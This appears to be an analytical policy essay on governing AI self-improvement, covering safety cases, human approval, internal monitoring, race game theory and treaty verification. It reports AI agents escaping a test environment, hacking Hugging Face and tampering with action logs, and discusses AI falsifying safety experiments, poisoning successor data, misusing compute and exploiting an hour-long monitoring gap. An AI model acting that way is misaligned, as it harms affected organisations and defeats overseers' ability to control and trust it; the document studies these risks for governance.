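Reviews before a public release deal largely with what customers might do, such as using a model to help make a weapon. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn of different dangers from a system that does research inside a company. It could put dangerous goals into its successor's training data, falsify safety experiments or use the company's computers for its own projects. A developer could pass every release test without showing that its staff would notice if a system did any of these things.

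Some internal systems may also not get a full review. Google DeepMind does its main capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, so a model used only internally might never have one. The company does, however, require a safety case for high-risk internal use once a model has crossed one of its research thresholds. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its staff use, if they are a substantial advance.

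OpenAI suggests five claims a developer could make about a model that might have harmful goals:

- The model cannot act autonomously.
- Its values lead it to avoid harm.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out harm.
- People and monitoring systems would catch it.
- It lacks the access it would need.

The first argument cannot be used for recursive self-improvement, because the system is supposed to work by itself. The last is hard to make, since a system needs code, data and a lot of computing power to train its successor. Developers must therefore base their case mainly on the model's values, its obedience and the people watching it.

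OpenAI proposes to test its monitoring by having people act as a hostile agent, or train one, and measuring how many harmful actions the monitors catch. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's rules for responding to alerts. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after its activity was detected. A safety case that relied on this procedure would have to show that nothing irreversible could happen in that hour.

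Evidence about an AI system's risks may come from the system itself. Anthropic warns that by the time AI can automate research, it may also be doing much of the risk analysis, so reviewers would have to consider whether it had manipulated the results. They would need some tests that people designed and ran without the AI's help.

A self-improving system also produces its own successor, and a safety case for one model is weak evidence that the next is safe. The case should therefore expire when the successor is ready, unless the developer can show that the argument still holds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, comes close to this idea. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. But it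 calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

### What meaningful approval requires

In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line barring any AI system from improving itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not say what counts as approval. Clymer and colleagues, from American, Canadian and Chinese institutions, took up this question in a paper after a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

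They argue that developers must understand how their systems are trained and tested, and the reasons to believe they are safe. Knowing the facts is not enough if nobody understands them. Developers should not let AI judge the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. They also need to detect AI agents that misuse computing power, since approving each official training run achieves little if agents can start others unnoticed.

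Suppose the current model writes a ten-page summary of its proposed successor, and an engineer signs it after checking that the test scores look good. By this standard, she has not given meaningful approval. To do so, she would need to know what had changed in the training data and why the tests could be trusted, and have enough time to investigate anything that seemed wrong.

"Thoroughly understand" is still hard to measure, and the paper does not propose a minimum standard. A company could test its approvers by occasionally planting a serious flaw in a proposal and checking whether they reject it. If they approve most of the flawed proposals, their signatures provide little protection.

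Clymer and colleagues want this understanding in place by the time AI automates most research, which they define as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic may have passed that point already. In March 2026, its research staff's median estimate was that AI made them four times as productive. If so, giving up AI would reduce their output by three-quarters, while losing half the staff would reduce it by roughly half. Such estimates are unreliable, but this one would have to be at least double the true figure for Anthropic not to have passed that point.

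The paper also recommends that developers quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and protect their software from theft by people or AI. It warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. It also noted that the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models in internal use. Over a year later, Chan and colleagues found that reporting rules still either failed to cover internal AI research properly or did not specify what companies should report.

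### How the rules worked in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI had not released the model involved, so a review held just before release would have come too late.

The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all such training and testing for its more capable models. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

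People also disagreed about whether OpenAI had crossed one of its own thresholds. Its framework has a Critical level for hacking ability as well as for self-improvement, with the same instruction to halt. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this was not Critical, "OpenAI needs to say much more about what's going on". Others read the threshold as requiring a more severe kind of attack. Only OpenAI could settle this, because it had written the threshold and held most of the evidence.

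On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed this. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update its rules before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting them on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

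OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and on 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the new safeguards the framework required, but a critic could reply that "halt further development" should have meant stopping all of it. The framework names no one other than OpenAI's own leaders and board to settle that disagreement.

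Accounts differ on whether the team responsible for these assessments still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported its disbandment in July, while OpenAI says it still exists.

Outsiders often learned of incidents late. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health data portal in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. A company may need time to investigate, but three months is longer than the whole Brookhaven collider review. A government deciding in August whether to let OpenAI give its agents more freedom would have lacked some of the most relevant evidence.

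The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported in November that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

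We don't know how many employees "many" refers to, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did this would never hold a release review for its most capable models, and would have to rely entirely on its rules for internal use. Anthropic's reply suggests that it sees this problem too.

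### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei named METR as an example of an organisation that could do this.

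Such evaluators could fix several weaknesses of reviews that start with a finished report. They could see which tests the company had left out and talk to the engineers who doubted the results. They would also learn of an incident within days, if the company gave them the access it promised. In the imaginary timetable, they could start in month 0, while people still approved every change to the code.

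Amodei cites banking as the precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority and can legally demand records and order changes, while an AI evaluator invited in by a company has only the powers the company grants. In Amodei's summary of the plan, evaluators verify, report and assess, but none of these tasks would let them stop a training run.

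Even legal powers may not be enough if supervisors hesitate to use them. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Working beside a company's staff for months makes supervisors well informed, but they may also come to share the staff's assumptions.

The terms of access therefore matter as much as the promise of access. Anthropic says that its outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and that they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Those rules would also suit embedded evaluators, who would need protection from dismissal for an unwelcome finding and a right to report a serious danger to a government without the company's permission. Anthropic redacted parts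 of METR's assessment, which shows why control over publication matters.

### Who should judge the limits

The strongest reason to leave these decisions to the companies is that they have the knowledge and can act on it quickly. OpenAI paused work in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face incident, whereas the US government took 14 months to replace its rules on dangerous pathogens. If a regulator had fixed a threshold for AI research in 2024, it might now be enforcing a definition that Anthropic has since revised several times for good reasons.

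But stopping quickly is a different task from judging whether it is safe to proceed. A company can keep the power to halt its own work at any time while someone else decides whether it may restart. And companies know more than outsiders partly because they keep evidence private. Outsiders with access could learn much of what they know.

AI self-improvement has had less outside scrutiny than other dangers. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and hacking risks but none for self-improvement. Outsiders may find a model's research ability harder to test, since the best evidence is the company's own rate of progress. But METR was able to study Anthropic's rate of progress once the company gave it access.

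Anthropic writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until third parties do this, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer will usually judge the arguments for the company's own models.

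## Game theory: deciding when others can launch too

If Brookhaven or CERN had cancelled its collider, that would have removed the risk, because nobody else was about to switch on an equivalent one. A company might not remove the risk by refusing to start recursive self-improvement (RSI), because several other companies and states could start it instead. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its general commitment to pause. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps show when that reasoning is sound.

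### A game with two developers

Conitzer imagines two developers who each decide whether to launch RSI. A launch gives one unit of benefit to the developer who launches and none to the other. It also does expected damage *r* to each of them, where *r* is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, in the same units. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a launch is good, a 1% chance of catastrophe makes *r* equal to 1.

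In the first version of the game, each launch adds its own risk. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B launches | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| **A holds back** | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 − *r* by launching and 0 by holding back. If B launches, A gets 1 − 2*r* by launching and −*r* by holding back. Launching is better by 1 − *r* either way, so A should launch whenever *r* is below 1, and so should B. But when both launch, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is a loss of 1/2 at *r* = 3/4, for example. Whenever *r* is between one half and 1, the developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both launch and end up worse off than if neither had.

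When *r* is below one half, both developers gain from launching. When it is above 1, launching hurts even the developer who launches, so anyone who understood the risk would hold back even without an agreement. People at the FAR.AI event disagreed about whether RSI is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in this version of the game the answer depends entirely on *r*.

The game includes only the two developers' payoffs, so a race that suits both of them can still be bad for other people. At *r* = 1/4, for example, each developer gains 1/2 when both launch, but a bystander who suffers the same damage and gets no benefit loses 1/2.

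### When a second launch adds no risk

The risks of separate launches may not add together. If RSI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which, a second launch would not change the risk.

| | B launches | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | 1 − *r*, 1 − *r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| **A holds back** | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

If B launches, A does better by launching too, however large *r* is, because the damage is the same either way and A at least gets the benefit. If B holds back, A should launch only if *r* is below 1. So when *r* is above 1, both launching and neither launching are stable outcomes, because neither developer can do better by changing course alone. At *r* = 3/2, each developer loses 1/2 if both launch, but a developer who holds back alone loses 3/2.

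Conitzer compares this to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one tenant's candles are enough to burn it down. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one tenant is already lighting them, the other is no safer for not doing so.

It seems strange that the tenants would ever end up there, since not lighting candles is the obvious starting point. Conitzer suggests that they were used to lighting tiny, harmless candles and kept the habit when only large ones were on sale. AI developers may similarly expect each other to press on with RSI because they have always pressed on with weaker systems.

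Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. The same arithmetic applies to an intermediate case, where a second launch adds half as much risk as the first.

| Risk added by a second launch | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both outcomes stable | Holding back is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | *r* from 1/2 to 1 | Never | *r* above 1 |
| Half as much | *r* from 2/3 to 1 | *r* from 1 to 2 | *r* above 2 |
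| None | Never | *r* above 1 | Never |

When both outcomes are stable, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to hold back. If a second launch adds no risk, A gets 1 − *r* by launching, whatever B does. If A holds back, it loses *r* if B launches and nothing otherwise. A should therefore hold back if the chance that B launches is below 1 − 1/*r*. At *r* = 3/2 that limit is one in three, so A needs to be fairly confident that B will hold back. At *r* = 10 it is nine in ten, so A should hold back even if B will probably launch.

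### Whether greater danger deters a race

That result suggests that developers who fear a worse catastrophe will be more careful, but Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a larger catastrophe does not slow the race to build AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. In his model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters will not work as warnings.

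Conitzer's second table shows a simple version of this effect. If B is certain to launch, A gains exactly 1 by launching too, regardless of *r*. Tan studies a race that is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. His argument is a good reason to expect trouble once a race has started, but it does not rule out that developers could have agreed to avoid one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Each continually chooses how fast to improve its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable. If it is high, keeping pace is still stable but constant racing is not.

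Even in this more hopeful model, restraint has to start early. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the firms keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to disaster.

Risk can also build up over many small steps. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so players who consider only one round have no reason to regret being unsafe. But if the accumulated chance of losing everything can exceed about 13%, both would expect to earn more over the whole game by playing safe. A developer that removes one human approval at a time could face the same problem, because each step may look worthwhile by itself.

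### Unequal rivals and hidden progress

Unlike real developers, those in Conitzer's model are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a leader and a laggard, that each either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safer. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state can still win, but its chances are lower if its rival races.

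Suppose the winner takes everything, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The formulas then imply that the leader should pause, whatever the laggard does, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard should keep racing against a paused leader until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those ratios, the leader's pause gives the laggard its best chance to overtake, so an agreement that only the leader wants is unlikely to last unless the laggard gets something in return.

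Secrecy makes restraint even harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. If safety research halves a firm's speed and a rival takes a year to notice cheating, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. At some intermediate levels of risk, firms keep to the slower pace only if the delay is short enough. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), faster detection of a rival's decision to stop also limits how far firms go past the point where they should have stopped.

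This is a practical worry, because companies may keep more of their advanced systems internal. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Any agreement would need a means of verification like this.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

So far the problem has been that developers want different things. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can act too readily even when everyone in it wants only the common good. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for the group, and that member is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

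Suppose a launch would be dangerous, and each of five independent developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With 20 developers it is 88%, even though each developer is no more likely to make a mistake.

More rivals also make it harder to trust that nobody will launch. In Conitzer's second game at *r* = 3/2, a developer should hold back if it faces one rival with a 10% chance of launching. With five such rivals, the chance that at least one launches is 41%, which is above the limit of one in three, so the developer should launch too.

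Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He released a dozen or two in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

#### Objections to the curse

Sensible people might correct for the problem themselves. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a developer's choice matters only if nobody else launches, in which case the others may have seen a danger the developer missed. It calculates that if 15 rational people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly, one who favours acting should act only about 15% of the time. Even then, a majority vote reduces mistakes much faster. A developer in a race may also misread its rivals' inaction, because they may be slower rather than more cautious.

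Others doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites people such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, who did great good against the wishes of those around them, and warns that a norm of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the critics may be right about the past. But the world could survive the mistakes of people who acted alone in the past and keep the benefits of their successes, whereas it might not survive a mistaken launch.

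In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three categories. By contrast, a chemist can safely be too optimistic about a new drug because later trials will probably reveal the mistake.

### The price of a veto

One remedy is to require several approvals. Suppose five independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of approving a dangerous launch and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one.

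| Approvals needed | Chance that a dangerous launch goes ahead | Chance that a safe launch is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all reviewers to agree causes the opposite error, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

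The right number of approvals depends on which mistake is worse. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the general rule in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. If safe and dangerous launches are equally likely before the review, three approvals are enough here as long as a dangerous launch does less than 9 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Four are best up to 729 times, and five up to about 59,000 times. Above that, even a unanimous vote is too weak to justify a launch, and the reviewers need better evidence.

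These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. As with safety arguments that share an assumption, requiring more approvals does little good if one misleading test could fool every reviewer. Allowing developers to resubmit rejected proposals also weakens the protection. If reviewers judged a dangerous proposal afresh each time, its chance of being approved at least once under majority voting would rise from 0.9% to about 8% over ten attempts.

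Voters may also disagree because a launch would affect them differently. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, considers this problem for cooling the planet with reflective particles, which one country could afford to do alone. He proposes requiring a supermajority, with its size based on how harmful it is to act wrongly compared with wrongly failing to act. In the simplest case, if imposing a launch on someone it would harm is nine times as bad as denying one to someone it would benefit, more than 90% of voters should have to agree.

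#### Who gets a vote

Limiting the vote to those who could launch would bias it toward launching. Bostrom and colleagues note that some parties are unable to launch only because they thought the project was a bad idea and so never developed the means. A vote among the companies closest to RSI would leave out researchers and governments that had stayed away from it for that reason. Any party that intends to launch whatever the result should arguably be excluded too, since it would influence the others without being bound by the vote.

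*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses computer chips that enforce agreed rules, suggests that giving every major party a veto could be justified when AI development might threaten everyone's existence. It also suggests applying the veto only to chips used for AI research, so that one objector could not shut down AI services that people already rely on.

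### The claim that someone else will launch anyway

A developer that uses its rivals as a reason to launch is making several claims that reviewers can check. It should have to give its estimate of *r* and say whether its own launch would add to the danger. A second launch adds a second chance of disaster if the main risk is an error in one company's code or security, but it may add very little if every developer relies on the same flawed method. The developer should also say why it expects others to launch and whether it has tried to reach an agreement with them.

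The kind of agreement developers need depends on the answers. If both outcomes are stable, a promise to hold back as long as the others do can be enough, because nobody gains by breaking it while the others keep it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer would gain by cheating, so the agreement needs a penalty. At *r* = 3/4, a developer gains 1/4 by cheating on a rival who holds back, so the expected penalty must be larger than 1/4.

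Neither kind works reliably if the developers disagree about *r*. A company that estimates *r* at 1/2 will launch even if it fully trusts a rival that estimates *r* at 3. Conitzer doubts that anyone yet understands the risks of RSI well enough to estimate them, so the developers may need to investigate *r* together before they can rely on each other's promises.

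## Draft rules and treaties: proposals for international authorisation

Rivals who want to limit what they all do must agree on what is forbidden, who can allow exceptions and how to detect cheating. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners, companies and governments have proposed terms for advanced AI. The proposals range from a single sentence to a treaty with fifteen articles. Only the treaty is detailed enough to apply to a real case without guessing what it means.

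### Seven sets of terms

In 2024, scientists proposed a red line against AI self-improvement without human approval, and said that developers should have to show they would not cross it.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

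Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote that statement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and show what such a ban might look like. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, needed. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The MIRI team would rather limit what models can do, but chose to limit operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a similar limit earlier,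 borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. The company acknowledged that a credible pause requires settling what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but left those questions open.

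Three months later its chief executive proposed slowing AI development without halting it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. His first step is to put outside evaluators inside each company. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. *Coordinated Pausing* examines four versions of such an agreement and also singles out this legal obstacle.

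The leaders' call of 21 September, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, had 22 signatories that day, none of them American or Chinese. They ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) followed three days later. In it, civil society groups complain that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The groups want governments to turn those limits into one threshold that independent experts verify, and to restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI) until developers can do it safely.

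| Proposal | Trigger | Who must prove what | Who decides | What lifts a halt | How cheating comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' red line, 2024 | AI improving itself without human approval | Developers, that they will not cross the line | Not specified | Explicit human approval | Registration of large training runs and audits |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
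| Scher and colleagues' treaty, 2025 | Training above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Developers must disclose all code and data and satisfy inspectors | The United States and China | Agreement between the two, perhaps after years of proven safety research | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and spying |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Left open | Each developer, that it has stopped | Left open | Left open | Systems that nobody has built yet |
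| Amodei, September 2026 | Progress outrunning safety work | Companies, that they have taken enough time over safety | Companies, then governments | No halt, only a slower pace | Evaluators inside each company |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Capability thresholds, not yet set | Companies must test models and admit independent evaluators | States, meeting through a new institution | No halt proposed | Verification and shared incident reports |
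| AI Safety Connect, September 2026 | A common threshold for RSI | Developers, that their systems meet safety requirements | An independent authority | Developers can do RSI safely | Auditors who choose their own tests and publish the results |

The leaders want states to meet when AI crosses a threshold, which may be too late to decide whether to launch. If the threshold is self-improvement, the process could already be running when states are invited. States would need a lower threshold that gave them time to meet and decide.

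The conditions for lifting a halt are also vague, even in the treaty. The MIRI team suggests that AI safety researchers might need a record of success lasting years, but leaves the details to negotiation. A developer would not know how to meet the conditions, so a halt that its supporters call temporary could last indefinitely.

### Who has to prove what

When nobody can tell whether a system is safe, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. AI Safety Connect wants developers to demonstrate safety to an independent authority, even for systems they use only internally. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants licensing rules that make companies guarantee safety before development and again before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of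 modern AI, also asked the Security Council for licensing. Under the draft MIRI treaty, anyone who exceeded the training limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

A draft American bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress does the reverse. Politico published it in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

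The government would have to convince a federal court that a model met this test. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. A critic quoted by Hashim points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model run.

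The burden of proof can decide whether a launch goes ahead. In the illustrative safety case for RSI discussed earlier, the full probability of catastrophe ranged from 0.15% to 10%, depending on how much people trusted the argument. Suppose the law sets the limit at 1%. If the developer has to prove that the risk is below 1%, the launch cannot go ahead, because the risk might be 10%. If the government has to prove that the risk is above 1%, the launch can go ahead on the same evidence, because the risk might be 0.15%.

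The word "imminent" makes the government's task harder still. The danger from a self-improving system might come months after launch, from a successor that did not exist when the process began. A court could reasonably find that no harm was imminent at launch, and by the time harm was imminent, it might be impossible to stop the process.

Putting the burden of proof on the government also gives developers a reason to test less. The company holds most of the evidence, and the government cannot cite in court a dangerous ability that the company did not test for. Outside evaluators might not find these abilities either, because they could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they assess. Payment could not depend on the results, but a company could still hire the least thorough evaluator. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, would require evaluators to hold licences.

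A court is a good safeguard against officials abusing their power. If officials could block a model on thin evidence, they could punish a company they disliked, and Hashim thinks this fear shaped the draft. But the law could instead let a company appeal against a refusal, so that a judge would still check the officials while the system stayed off. Hashim also credits the draft with good rules on security and with ways of handling escapes and automated AI research.

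Anthropic had recently supported stronger powers. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June essay in which Amodei proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment if independent assessors judged the risk unacceptable. Anthropic says the bill represents the proposals it has advocated since then. After the criticism, it said it would revise the part that overrides state laws.

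Developers can also fairly complain that nobody can guarantee a new kind of system is safe, and that none of these proposals gives a figure for acceptable risk. Without one, a duty to prove safety could in effect ban such systems, even though nobody had openly voted for a ban.

### How verification could work

Verification is how one party confirms that another is keeping an agreement. It is easiest for computing hardware, because leading developers need thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Governments could therefore record chips as they leave the factory and track each one to its data centre.

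The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to move every large group of chips to a declared site. "Large" means more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of 16 such chips working at full speed could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup>.

Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to check what they are being used for. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and heat, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gave the declared result. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training a model usually needs much more communication between chips than running a finished one, so slow connections would make it hard to train a new model but still allow an existing one to run.

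Arms control offers precedents for most of these measures. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh the vehicles that came out. Under a later treaty, START I, each side shared data from its missile tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and has put more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material. As the MIRI team acknowledges, these examples show that governments can accept such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI.

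Research is harder to monitor than chips, because it can be done on a whiteboard. The MIRI team wants to ban work that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. It estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the top companies. Governments could interview them and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers could report anonymously and claim asylum abroad, and contracts forbidding them to speak out would have no legal force. Paying researchers to do other work may well be more effective than threatening them. The precedent is a centre founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

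*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need major investment. Anthropic is less hopeful, warning that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that the world took decades to build the systems and trust behind earlier treaties. These views are partly compatible, because a large data centre is easy to see from a satellite but a forbidden training run inside it looks much like permitted work.

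### Where verification is weakest

The treaty's most predictable weakness is that training AI takes less computation over time. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and 16 chips in a basement could train it in a week. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, and its long-term success depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to check.

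A more urgent problem is that the treaty controls training more tightly than the use of existing models. According to the 2025 proposal, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence, but governments would also have to control what those models were doing once AI could automate much of AI research. That point may have arrived, given how much of Anthropic's research AI already does with little supervision. An inspector might be unable to tell thousands of AI agents doing research from thousands doing customer service, since both are finished models running on permitted chips.

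The treaty's rules for surprise inspections also have a loophole. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council agrees unanimously. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the MIRI team took as its model, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The team relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to monitor each other's countries independently. That would probably reveal a huge secret data centre, but intelligence that a government cannot publish may not persuade other countries to act.

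Detecting a violation does not necessarily stop it either. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The AI treaty therefore permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. A strike might work against a small country, but using force against the United States or China could start a nuclear war. To restrain those two countries, the treaty depends mainly on each believing that superintelligence would endanger its own people too.

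### Where the United States and China stand

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A few days later, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House expected a new bilateral dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

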